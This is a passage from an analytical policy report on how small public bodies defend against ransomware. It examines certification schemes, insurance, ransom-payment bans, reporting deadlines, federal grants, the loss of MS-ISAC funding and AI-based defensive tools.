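Pye Tait found signs of such sorting. Certified organisations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, and the evaluation suggests they may be more inclined to take security seriously. A fairer comparison would use organisations that got certified only because a customer demanded it. About 35% of users in the survey said their main reason for getting certified was that government contracts required it, so there may be enough to study.

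The survey covered 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. Of the current and former holders, 91% said the scheme had made them more confident that they were protected. But uncertified organisations were similarly confident, which the evaluation puts down to likely overconfidence. The minister also said that organisations whose suppliers must hold the certificate have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. In the survey, only 8% of users had noticed such a reduction, and 57% said it was too difficult to judge.

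Certification can save time. Cafcass, the public body that advises England's family courts about children, told the evaluators that security questionnaires used to take up to four hours each. A supplier that received one from each of 100 customers could spend up to 400 hours answering them, and each customer would still need somebody who could judge the answers.

The control on security updates may be too slow for current attacks. Cafcass says it installs updates within 14 days of release, but attackers may now exploit a new flaw within days of its discovery. A certificate based on a 14-day limit could reassure a council without protecting it from those attacks, although the other four controls would still help.

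Adoption is also low. In February 2024, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible British organisations (fewer than 1%) held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

### What insurers can require

An insurer can also set standards, by refusing to cover applicants who lack particular protections or by charging them more. Unlike a certifier, it loses money when its judgment is wrong. Kirbys Solicitors, a small law firm in the Pye Tait evaluation, found it easier to buy cyber insurance after certification because the certificate showed insurers that the firm took cyber risk seriously.

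Certified British organisations with a turnover under £20 million can also get £25,000 of insurance at no extra cost, including round-the-clock legal and technical help. That help may be worth more to a tiny council than the insurance money. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) reports that Redcar and Cleveland council, in northern England, put its losses from a 2020 attack at about £8.7 million. The attack left around 135,000 people without online access to public services.

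Comparisons of claims between organisations with different protections have the same problem as the Cyber Essentials data. Adam's *Quantifying ROI* reports a study, commissioned by Sophos, in which claims by organisations that paid a company to monitor and respond to threats were on average 97.5% smaller than claims by those that had only protective software on their machines. Sophos sells such monitoring, and organisations that buy it may be richer and better run.

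Insurers also need to ask which accounts lack multi-factor authentication, not just whether the applicant uses it. Nearly all the victims of stolen logins in the 2026 Sophos survey had some multi-factor authentication, so the general question would not have flagged them. A town with one IT employee may not know which accounts lack it, and a wrong answer could give the insurer grounds to dispute a claim.

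### AI tools that nobody reviews

Certification works only if someone checks for it before the town starts using a product, and that may never happen with AI tools. Some staff use free personal accounts, so no purchase triggers a check. A department head may be able to buy a cheap subscription without approval, and a supplier can add an AI feature to permitting software the town bought years ago.

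A rule based on price would not cover any of the three. A better rule would require approval for any tool that can open residents' records or send messages in the town's name, whatever it costs. The contract could also require the supplier to notify the town of any new AI feature and leave it off until the town agrees.

Certificates for cloud products do not remove the main risk of AI agents either. In the planning office example, most of the damage came from letting the agent use the planner's own account. A product with GovRAMP's highest status could do the same harm if the town gave it that much access. GovRAMP has identified changes to cover generative AI, but a supplier's certificate does not limit what a town connects to the tool. The town needs contract terms that provide limited accounts for the agent, a log of its actions that the town can keep, and a way to switch it off.

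A small town will struggle to get enforceable security requirements into its contracts alone. According to ITIF, many government contracts have none. ITIF recommends joint purchasing and model contract language from CISA. A supplier would find it much harder to ignore seventy towns insisting on the same clause than one, and a single lawyer could write the clause for all of them.

### Standards and reporting duties

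Some governments set standards that public bodies themselves must meet. Florida required local governments to adopt security standards based on NIST's framework by 2025, according to CPO Magazine. New York's 2025 law requires yearly security training for all state and local employees. The state provides the training free, but ITIF notes that the law does not fund the upgrades that small governments need.

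Several places also set deadlines for reporting attacks. The table gives the British plans as the government announced them on December 3, 2026.

| Place | Who must report attacks | Deadline | Ransom payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | State and local government, schools, colleges | 24 hours | Banned, as is contact with attackers |
| Florida | State agencies, counties, municipalities | 12 hours | Banned for the same bodies |
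| New York | State and local government | 72 hours | Not banned |
| UK (planned) | Medium and large organisations | 72 hours, then again after 28 days | Banned for public bodies and critical infrastructure |

An early report may let other towns block the same attack. Reporting could also fill some of the gaps in the public record if states publish the totals. But the deadline falls when the victim is busiest. Florida gives a town 12 hours after finding locked computers to report to the state's security operations centre, the state police's cybercrime office and the county sheriff, according to Hunton's *Florida Enacts Law Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Cyber Ransoms*. The town's only IT employee might spend those hours unplugging machines. A single phone number for all three would preserve most of the benefit and take less of the town's time.

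The time that compliance takes is a more serious objection to broad standards. ITIF describes small agencies moving staff from practical defence to paperwork and audits because health, school and police data each come with separate federal rules. Suppose a town's only IT employee works 1,800 hours a year and spends four hours a week, or about 200 hours a year, documenting compliance. Checking newly disclosed flaws, at the 28 hours a month estimated earlier, would take another 336 hours. The two tasks would take about 30% of the employee's year before any updates are installed.

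A standard can be worth the time it takes if it makes a council fix something, but paperwork that only describes existing weaknesses takes time away from fixing them. A state could reduce the burden by asking a town to pass a backup test instead of writing a backup policy.

### The case for banning ransom payments

In November 2021, North Carolina became the first state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms. Florida followed in July 2022. According to StateScoop, North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including schools and courts, while Florida's leaves out educational institutions.

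The main argument for banning ransom payments, made by the Home Office, is that criminals invest in attacks because they expect victims to pay, so attacks will eventually fall if payments stop. In the attacker's profit rule, a ban lowers *p*, the chance that a victim pays. If an attempt on a town has a 50% chance of success, the ransom is $100,000 and one victim in five pays, the attacker collects an average of $10,000 per attempt. A human crew that spends $8,000 on each attempt would stop once fewer than 16% of victims paid. An attacker whose AI agent costs $500 per attempt would continue until fewer than 1% did. A ban that most towns obeyed could therefore deter the human crew, but it would deter the attacker using the agent only if almost no victims paid in secret.

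Stolen data weakens the argument further, because criminals can sell it or use it for fraud. If each break-in yields data worth *s*, an attack is profitable when *q*(*pR* + *s*) is greater than *C*. If *s* is $2,000 and no victim pays, an attempt on the same town still returns $1,000 on average, which is less than the crew's costs but twice the agent's.

A ban on ransom payments might still prevent some outages, even where it cannot prevent the break-ins. A criminal who wants only to sell data has little reason to lock a town's files and draw attention. North Carolina's law may also push criminals toward stealing data without encrypting it, because the law covers attackers who encrypt data, and CPO Magazine reports that it is unclear whether it covers extortion based on theft alone. Residents would then suffer more leaks but fewer lost services, which would be better for people who depend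 on emergency dispatch or benefits.

### What victims lose under a ban

Opponents argue that a ban on ransom payments harms the bodies least able to recover without paying. In Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022), security researcher Erick Galinkin warns that victims could lose data permanently unless the state also invests in backups. North Carolina's law provided no money for backups. Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consulting firm in the state, predicts that officials will break the law as soon as an attack cripples a 911 centre.

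The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which organisations that paid a ransom had average total costs of $5.06 million, excluding the ransom, compared with $5.17 million for those that did not pay. Paying may help more than this small difference suggests, because organisations with useless backups are probably more likely to pay and might have done much worse if they hadn't. An average across large companies is also a poor guide for a town whose only copy of its tax records is locked.

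A ban can still help a small body by settling in advance whether to pay a ransom, so that its insurer cannot press it into a hurried decision, as happened to Lake City's council. North Carolina also offers victims help in place of the ransom. They have to consult the state's IT department, and a task force that includes the National Guard and local government IT specialists usually visits them. The state's IT chief said, though, that recovery could take weeks.

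Bans could also make victims hide attacks. In 2021, a senior FBI official told senators that 25% to 35% of cyber incidents already went unreported. According to Lawfare, he expected a ban to raise that share and to let criminals blackmail victims who had paid illegally. Public bodies would find it harder than companies to hide a payment, since a council normally has to approve large payments and account for them. But a supplier or an insurer could pay on a public body's behalf, so a ban needs to cover them too.

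### North Carolina before and after

The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *NC's Whole of State* (2021) counted 17 ransomware reports from local governments, community colleges and public schools from 2016 to 2019, and 17 more in 2020. In the first half of 2022, after the ban on ransom payments, attackers hit two cities, two counties, two school districts, three colleges and a state agency, and none of the ten paid.

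At that pace, 2022 would have ended with 20 attacks, more than in 2020. This does not show that the ban failed, because attacks were rising across the country and the same law made reporting compulsory, so the state probably heard about attacks it would previously have missed. Reported attacks had also fallen in 2021, before the ban could have had much effect, so the count can change considerably for other reasons. The absence of payments is better evidence that the law changed victims' behaviour, although the state might not know about a secret payment.

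Attacks have continued since North Carolina's ban on public bodies paying ransoms. The city of Thomasville was among the victims in June 2025, more than three years after the ban, according to Comparitech's *Ransomware gang says it hacked the Thomasville, NC local government* (2025). Yearly totals could show whether the law has reduced attacks, which a single case cannot. At about 17 reports a year, a halving would probably be visible within a few years, especially in comparison with neighbouring states that require reports but allow payment. The state could publish the totals without revealing which towns were attacked, the concern that led it to withhold victims' names in 2022.

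### Britain's planned ban

Britain intends to go further by banning ransom payments by all public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. In a 2025 consultation, 72% of respondents supported a ban for these bodies (Quinn, *UK Gov To Crack Down on Ransomware Payouts*). On December 3, 2026, the government confirmed that it would put the ban, which is not yet law, into its National Security Bill (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026).

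It is unclear how often British public bodies currently pay ransoms. *Ransomware payment ban* (Horton, 2025) reports a survey by the security company Semperis in which 83% of public sector organisations had paid a ransom within a year. That cannot be true of the whole sector, because the UK has more than 20,000 schools and the data protection regulator received only 958 ransomware reports from all kinds of organisations in the year to September 2024. The figure may cover only organisations that criminals had successfully attacked. If so, payment is common among victims, and a ban would have to change what many of them do.

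The government also dropped a proposal that other victims should tell officials before paying, which would have let it block some payments (Martin, 2026, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks, but smaller ones will not. Criminals who stop attacking councils could therefore turn to small companies, including those that run councils' IT, where payment remains legal and many attacks may go unreported.

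Experts also doubt that criminals will check who is covered before they attack, because most choose victims by opportunity. The attacker in Amazon's account, for example, broke into whichever firewalls had weak passwords. The government will not publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators, so criminals may not know that some of them are not allowed to pay. Councils and schools are easier to recognise, but an intruder who recognises one only after getting in has already done most of the work of the attack and may lock its files anyway.

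The government announced £90 million alongside the ban to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to attacks. Councils and schools, which will no longer be able to pay ransoms, need similar help with backups before the ban takes effect. ITIF likewise recommends that American states provide dedicated funds for small governments' security and backup systems before banning payments.

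## Has federal support made them safer?

The federal government has paid for some of small governments' upgrades and backups. By 2022 it was funding the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, free scans and advice from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the shared security service run by the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). Since 2025 it has let the grant money run out, shrunk CISA and stopped funding MS-ISAC.

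### What the grants bought

Congress spread SLCGP's $1 billion over four fiscal years: $200 million in 2022, $400 million in 2023, $300 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2025. According to GAO's *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), each state had to pass at least 80% of its award to local governments, and at least 25% of that local share to rural communities. If states had divided the 80% equally among all 91,438 local governments, each would have received about $8,700, or $2,200 a year. That could pay for some software licences and training, but not for an employee, so states had good reason to spend the money on shared services instead.

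Every state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico each receive at least 1% of each year's money, and four smaller territories receive 0.25% each. At least 53% of the money therefore goes out in fixed shares, regardless of population or risk. Congress told CISA to study a formula based on risk and report by September 30, 2024. CISA had not done so when GAO published its review in April 2025.

By August 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories for 839 projects. This was 29% of the money for the first two years.

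| Type of project | Projects | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment upgrades | 187 | $22m |
| Risk assessments | 94 | $20m |
| Training | 69 | $15m |
| Monitoring for intruders | 43 | $22m |
| Multi-factor authentication | 43 | $4m |
| Security contractors | 34 | $8m |
| Incident response | 8 | $1m |
| Recovery after an attack | 3 | $0.25m |
| Other single-purpose projects | 25 | $5m |
| Projects with several purposes | 333 | $75m |

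Projects for incident response and recovery received less than 1% of the money, although working backups did more than almost anything else to shorten outages in the towns that ransomware hit. The true share for recovery is probably higher, because some of the equipment and multi-purpose projects may have included backups. Since fiscal 2023, CISA has also required projects to address a list of good practices, including the ability to rebuild systems from backups. Recipients have until the end of their four-year grant period to start on these practices.

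GAO found that DHS followed the law when it reviewed applications, and that all seven applicants in its sample were eligible. Officials from nine states and territories spoke well of the programme in interviews with GAO, but worried about how to keep projects going after the grants ended. GAO did not examine whether towns with grants had fewer breaches or recovered faster, and it was too early to do so because most of the money was still unspent in 2024. The law also requires CISA to report to Congress every year on the programme's effectiveness. CISA's first report, in June 2024, covered only the 2022 money.

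The poorest towns may have had the most trouble using the grants. Recipients had to pay 10% of the cost in 2022 and 20% in 2023. North Dakota's security chief, Chris Gergen, says in StateScoop's *New state, local cyber grant rules prohibit spending on MS-ISAC* that the growing share kept many local governments from taking part until the state legislature agreed to pay it. A town with no security budget would struggle to find $10,000 for a $50,000 project. In states that did not cover the local share, the money may therefore have gone to towns that were already better off.

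### An extended programme with no new money

News reports differ on whether the programme still exists, partly because its legal authority and its funding ended at different times. The authority lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget. That November, Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, but added no money for new grants, according to StateTech (2025). CyberScoop reported that a spending package in January would extend it again, to September 30, 2026.

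A third extension of SLCGP is doubtful. In August 2026, a stopgap funding bill extended a related law, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). SLCGP is not on the bill's list of expiring laws to extend (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*).

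The House of Representatives passed a longer renewal, the PILLAR Act, on November 18, 2025 (WaTech, *Renewed funding for state and local cybersecurity advances in Congress*, 2025). It would fund the programme through 2033, but it stalled in the Senate (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, 2026). In June 2026, a coalition of state and local associations asked the Senate for $300 million to fund one more year. Quinlan describes this as roughly the programme's average annual budget, though the average was $250 million.

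Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, arguing that the money helps smaller governments defend against faster, AI-powered attacks (StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026)). Their chances improved the next day, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Experts expect the new majority to revive cybersecurity grants for struggling local utilities after it takes control in January 2027 (Geller's *What to expect from Democrats’ cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (2026)).

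Older grants are still paying for work. Wisconsin Emergency Management accepted applications for the state's 2024 money until October 30, 2026. Each year's award lasts four years, so the 2025 grants could pay for projects until about 2029.

### CISA's free scans

CISA scans public bodies' internet-facing systems for known flaws and tells the owners what it finds. The service is free, and a town can sign up without a security specialist, though somebody still has to install the fixes. CISA also offers phishing tests and help with planning, and it has regional advisers and a coordinator for each state who can visit a town.

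Of the federal programmes, the scans come closest to having outcome data. CISA (2025) analysed 7,791 organisations enrolled in scanning between August 2022 and August 2024, which included water systems and government bodies but also hospitals and communications companies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the time organisations took to fix flaws already used in real attacks fell by 50% for critical flaws and 25% for high-severity ones. The number of such flaws on their networks also continued to fall.

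The analysis had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of this was due to the scans. Suppose enrolled organisations cut their average repair time for a critical flaw from 30 days to 15, while similar organisations without scans cut theirs from 30 to 20 because suppliers made updates easier to install. The scans would then account for five of the 15 days saved. An earlier analysis of the effect of CISA's goals, covering nearly 3,500 organisations and included in *Cybersecurity Performance Goals*, described a downward trend in exploited flaws even before CISA published the goals. Some of the later improvement might have happened without the scans.

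CISA could make a better comparison with data it already has, because a newly enrolled town's first scan shows how many flaws a town has without the service. If towns that enrolled in 2024 had many more old flaws on their first scan than towns CISA had by then been scanning for two years, the service was probably helping; if the numbers were similar, it was probably making little difference. Towns that volunteer early may be better run, which would bias the comparison. But GAO notes that SLCGP recipients had to sign up for CISA's services during their grant, so the fairest comparison would use towns that enrolled because of that rule and not because they were unusually careful.

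Even if repair times did halve, that may not be enough, because attackers may now exploit a new flaw within days. The scans also cannot detect a reused password or an untested backup. They are most useful for finding forgotten systems and login pages that a town can take off the internet, like those on the firewalls in Amazon's account of the Russian-speaking attacker.

CISA has had fewer people to help with this since 2025. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had "dramatically downsized" the agency and reorganised its partnership programmes, which left many state and local officials unsure how much they could rely on it. CISA replied that it regularly gives them threat intelligence, expertise and free tools. The cuts probably affect advice more than scans, which are largely automatic and take little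 extra work for each added town. That would hurt the smallest bodies most, since they are the least able to act on a scan report without someone to explain it. Starks (2026), in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*, expects the new Congress to examine the agency's budget cuts closely.

### What MS-ISAC did, and who left

For more than 20 years, MS-ISAC offered state and local governments free membership. Its round-the-clock security operations centre warned members about intrusions and helped them respond. For Henley's city with one IT employee, this was the closest thing to overnight security staff. Members also got sensors that detect suspicious network traffic, a service that blocks known malicious web addresses, analysis of suspicious files, and forums where they could ask each other for advice. Some services, such as protective software for individual computers,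 could cost extra.

Federal funding ended on September 30, 2025, and MS-ISAC began charging for membership. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the lowest fee, for bodies with budgets under $25 million, would be $1,495 a year. On the day the funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of 70%.

More than half of the remaining members did not have to pay for their own membership. Fifteen states had bought memberships for all their localities, covering 2,895 members. About 2,700 other localities had joined directly, as had 21 states and two territories. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, gave free or discounted membership to 254 of the 1,592 members in the smallest budget group. The center's chief executive, John Gilligan, called keeping almost half of the states at such short notice a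 "huge success".

Protection fell less than membership did. Many members had signed up for a free service and hardly used it, and when the Center began removing non-payers in the spring of 2026, it started with these members. It was still receiving data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before. But thousands of bodies had neither cancelled nor paid by mid-June, so some of the loss may have come later.

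Former members also lost different amounts of protection. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access to shared information about threats. Kentucky left after reviewing its own cybersecurity programmes and deciding that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment". Kentucky's judgment deserves weight because, as a customer, it had no reason to favour either side. But a state with its own programmes needs MS-ISAC less than a town with none, so the fee could be good value for one of Kentucky's small counties even if it was poor value for the state.

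### Was MS-ISAC redundant?

CISA argued that it already offered the same services, according to StateScoop's *MS-ISAC loses federal support for threat intelligence, incident response*. If so, that would be a good reason to stop paying, because in Varian's best-effort case a second team that finds the same malicious address adds nothing. Gilligan replied that no facts supported CISA's claim, and attributed it to a rushed spending review that relied on AI.

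CISA's and MS-ISAC's descriptions of their own services allow a rough check. CISA (2025) describes its services in its statement on the end of the agreement, and the Center for Internet Security's *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center* and Cybersecurity Dive list MS-ISAC's member benefits.

| A town's need | CISA | MS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws | Free scans | Vulnerability service, for an extra fee |
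| Someone watching at night | – | Network sensors and round-the-clock centre |
| Blocking malicious web addresses | – | Included |
| Help during an attack | Coordinates the response | Helps with detection and response |
| News of threats | Bi-monthly calls for state and local security teams, other updates | Alerts, advisories and weekly reports |
| Advice | Regional advisers and state coordinators | Webinars, forums and other members |

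CISA's scans, assessments and general advice do overlap with MS-ISAC's, but CISA's list includes no replacement for night-time monitoring. CISA told bodies that use MS-ISAC's network sensors to keep dealing with the Center directly. Robert Beach, a city technology chief in Florida who sits on MS-ISAC's executive committee, says that more than 90% of the state and local threat intelligence CISA distributes comes from MS-ISAC. Beach has an interest in the argument, but if the figure is roughly right, CISA was passing on much of MS-ISAC's work rather than duplicating it. An anonymous CISA employee said the agency had "nothing new" to offer in the near future to make up for the loss.

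Gilligan argues that local governments would not spend scarce money on MS-ISAC if it duplicated free services. Thousands did pay, which is some evidence that it was not wholly redundant. By the same reasoning, the 13,000 members who left did not think it was worth the fee. Neither inference is reliable, because a town below the security poverty line may be unable to pay for something it badly needs.

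### Why the funding totals differ

Press reports differ widely on how much funding MS-ISAC lost. Cybersecurity Dive puts the annual agreement between DHS and the Center at $48.5 million. The government withdrew about $1 million of it in February 2025, which shut down a sister service for election offices. It withdrew another $10 million in March and let the rest expire in September.

CISA told StateScoop in March that the $10 million was "less than half" of what it gave the Center. *Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) loses federal funding*, an article by Dowdall, Mellerio and colleagues for the National Association of Counties, put it at just under half of MS-ISAC's funding, which implies a total of a little over $20 million. But $10 million is 21% of $48.5 million, which fits CISA's wording and not the article's. Most likely, "less than half" became "just under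 half" in the retelling. The $48.5 million may also cover work for CISA beyond MS-ISAC, which would be another explanation.

Dowdall and colleagues also report a separate $10 million cut to the election service. CISA's statement gave $10 million as the figure for the activities it had discontinued at both services, so the association may have counted the same cut twice. The best estimate of the yearly federal contribution is therefore $48.5 million, or about $2,600 for each of the 18,574 members. This is also close to the $50 million a year that Senator Mark Warner proposed in a June 2026 bill to restore the funding.

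The Center covered part of the gap itself, so members lost support in stages. Its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* says it had been paying for the defunded services since March 6, 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive puts the cost at roughly $1 million a month.

### Grant money that could not buy membership

In August 2025, the rules for the last year of SLCGP, worth $91.7 million, barred recipients from spending the money on MS-ISAC's services, so a town could not use its grant to replace the free membership it had lost. The CISA employee who said the agency had nothing new to offer also said CISA was directing local governments to those grants to cover their new costs.

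The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which administers the grants, relaxed the rule on June 16, 2026. According to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*, recipients could buy individual services from groups such as MS-ISAC but could not pay a membership fee that covered several services. FEMA said it could not tell whether such a fee was reasonable without a price for each service. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026) lists network monitoring and penetration testing among the services that grants could now pay for, as long as each had its own price and the buyer followed federal purchasing rules.

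Auditors can reasonably want an itemised price. But a single yearly fee is the easiest purchase for a town with one IT employee, and buying services separately under federal rules means more paperwork for the same protection. The restriction seems to have ended. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* announces that state and local governments can now use the grants for membership too. By then, the programme had no new money, so only recipients with unspent grants could benefit.

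### Could the withdrawal serve as a test?

The government's withdrawal of MS-ISAC from thousands of towns at once is a rare natural experiment, in which events rather than an experimenter decide who gets a security service. If the towns that lost MS-ISAC suffered more attacks afterwards than similar towns that kept it, that would be evidence that the service had protected them.

The rise in attacks in 2026 is not evidence that federal support made public bodies safer. Comparitech counted more attacks worldwide in the first half of the year than in the second half of 2025, but fewer than in the first half of 2025, when federal money still paid for most of MS-ISAC's work. Whether attacks rose or fell after the cut therefore depends on the starting point. More than two-thirds of the attacks were also outside the United States, where the end of American funding can have had little effect. Cheaper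 AI tools, or many other changes in the criminal market, could have raised the number of attacks even without the cut.

A proper test would compare the change in attacks on bodies that left MS-ISAC with the change in attacks on bodies that stayed. Suppose attacks rise from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 in a year among those that left, and from 1.0 to 1.3 among those that stayed. Attacks on the first group would probably have risen by 0.3 anyway, so the estimated effect of leaving is 0.2 per 1,000, not 0.5.

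This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, and they may not have. A state that leaves because of a deficit, as Washington did, may also cut its IT staff, which would make losing MS-ISAC look more harmful than it was. If a state leaves because its own programmes are good, as Kentucky says it did, its towns may already be safer, which would hide real harm from leaving. The fifteen states that bought membership for all their localities offer a better comparison, because small towns there kept the service without having to choose or pay for it. Researchers could match these towns with towns of similar size across the border in states that left.

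The small number of attacks is a bigger problem. At Comparitech's rate of about one known attack a year per 1,000 local governments, the roughly 13,000 bodies that left would have about 13 known attacks a year. By chance alone, the count would vary between about six and 20 in most years, so researchers could easily miss a 50% increase in risk. Losing the service could even lower the number of known attacks, since a town with no monitoring may never discover that someone has copied its files.

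The start date is also unclear, because the Center kept essential services running for a month or two after September 2025 and was still removing non-paying members in June 2026. Many towns were spending older federal grants during the same period. The cuts at CISA affected both the towns that stayed in MS-ISAC and those that left, so comparing the two groups could not detect the effect of those cuts.

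Measures that don't depend on known attacks would give an answer sooner. CISA's scans could show whether the towns that left are now slower to fix dangerous flaws than those that stayed. Investigators could also record how long each intruder went unnoticed. Both would require records from before September 2025, as well as the date each body actually lost its services and the other grants and state programmes it had.

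The Center could also produce better evidence in future. It offers free or discounted membership to bodies that can show severe financial difficulty. If more apply than it can afford to help, it could choose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would then differ only by chance, and a few hundred towns would be enough to compare how quickly each group fixes its flaws.

### Scores before and after support

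Some governments have tried to measure the effect of support directly. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, scored local bodies before and after its support programme. These scores can show whether anything changed inside a town hall, whereas the list of approved projects in GAO's review shows only what officials planned to buy.

A better score afterwards would not prove that the support caused the improvement. Bodies that apply for help may already have decided to improve, and staff may learn what the assessors look for. Like CISA's scan figures, the French method lacks a comparison with similar bodies that received no support. It also measures preparation rather than how a town copes with an attack.

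The United States could have built a similar record. SLCGP recipients had to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review every year, so many should have scores from several years of their grants. Bodies that completed the review without receiving a grant could have served as the comparison group. But the bulletin that relaxed FEMA's spending rule in June 2026 also dropped the review requirement, and said only that another assessment might replace it. The existing scores are hard to use because the review is anonymous. Gergen, who had spent some of North Dakota's grant money on security assessments, said he wished MS-ISAC would show his office how the state's local governments had scored.

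## Can small public bodies use AI for their own defence?

As federal support shrank, AI companies began offering public bodies cheap or free use of their models to find and fix weaknesses. Someone still has to run these tools, and some towns have nobody to do it. Randy Rose says a small body's IT leader might also be the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*.

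### What the tools can do

A model can sort alerts by comparing each one with recent activity on the same account or computer and setting aside those with an ordinary explanation. It can rank security updates by checking new flaws against a list of the products the town uses. It can compare settings with recommended practice to find problems such as accounts without multi-factor authentication. It can also review code for flaws and draft a recovery plan that lists the town's systems in the order staff should restore them.

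AI companies promote code review heavily, but it is probably the least useful of these jobs to a town. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) reports that one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Claude Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in twelve days, which Booz Allen thinks would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. But a town that buys its software has little code of its own to review. It would gain more from a check of its settings, since intruders often use forgotten accounts and exposed login pages.

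A recovery plan drafted by AI would help Henley's city, which had none. Somebody still has to test the backups and keep a paper copy of the plan in case ransomware locks the file. Ranking updates also requires a list of the products the town uses, which many public bodies struggle to maintain, according to Axios.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Some organisations with early access to Mythos reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, although finding flaws was easier than ever.

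The town in the earlier illustration had 340 newly disclosed flaws to check each month, of which 34 mattered. Suppose its IT employee has 30 hours a month for this, and needs five minutes to judge a flaw and an hour to install and test a fix. Without help, the employee judges ten flaws on average to find one that matters, so each fix takes 110 minutes. If an AI tool picks out the 34, the employee only has to confirm each one, and a fix takes 65 minutes.

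| Help from AI | Dangerous flaws on the list | Fixed in 30 hours | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 16 | 18 |
| Ranks the flaws | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| Ranks them and finds 20 more weaknesses | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| Ranks them and halves installation time | 34 | 34 | 0 |

Finding 20 more weaknesses doesn't make the town less safe, because they were already there and an attacker with similar tools could find them too. But the longer list helps only if some of the new items are more urgent than those the employee would otherwise have fixed. The table also depends on the ranking being right. If the tool wrongly dismisses 5% of the dangerous weaknesses, about two a month go unfixed without anyone knowing.

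Flaws are hardest to fix in operational technology. According to *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026), plant operators often cannot take control systems offline to install patches, so known flaws can stay open for years. When Anthropic announced a programme to support the companies that protect such systems, it conceded that "critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

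In July 2026, suspected Iran-linked attackers hit water and wastewater utilities in at least 12 states and caused several temporary shut-offs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* describes attacks that disrupted internet-connected industrial controllers at water systems in several states. Disconnecting a controller from the internet requires someone who knows the plant, but it doesn't require AI. The Texas pilot therefore offers utilities hands-on help with repairs as well as assessments.

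After the water attacks, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that teams used this support to develop fixes and confirm that they worked while the water kept running. It does not give the number of utilities or their size.

### Who can get the tools

Anthropic gave large organisations access to Mythos Preview first, releasing it to a small group in April 2026 and later adding about 150 organisations. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic estimated that for most members, a major attack on the organisation could affect more than 100 million people. In May, security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google asking to join projects that test new models.

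Anthropic made its offer to state, local, tribal and territorial governments in June. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that smaller governments could apply for weekly training and up to $100,000 in credits, from a total of $15 million. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) reports that the company capped the group at 100 members. Contrary to GovTech's headline, the credits paid for publicly available models, not Mythos, according to StateScoop.

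The first group included local governments, but StateScoop doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether any were small. By October, Anthropic had given models and technical support to more than half of US states. Split evenly among all 91,438 local governments, $15 million would be about $164 each.

OpenAI's offer is larger but covers far more recipients. In September, it committed $1 billion to help water utilities, grid operators, local governments, community banks, charities and others, starting in the United States, with the aim that they use it within six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that the commitment is in credits, access and training, not cash.

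A week later, OpenAI agreed with the federal government's purchasing agency to approve every verified government body for Daybreak Blue, its service for common defensive work. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets the price at half the commercial rate until the end of 2028. A town with no security budget may struggle to pay even that, and would still need someone to use the service.

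The $1 billion also supports a pilot with MS-ISAC that combines access to the models with guided training and hands-on help. OpenAI has not said how many bodies are in the first group, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The pilot lasts six months, so results are unlikely before about March 2027.

Other tools are open only to selected or verified users. Microsoft is letting select agencies and partners preview a system in which teams of AI agents find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*). Since November 30, verified public-sector security teams in the United States have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2. A town with no security team would probably need its state or a supplier to use Mythos 5.2 on the town's behalf.

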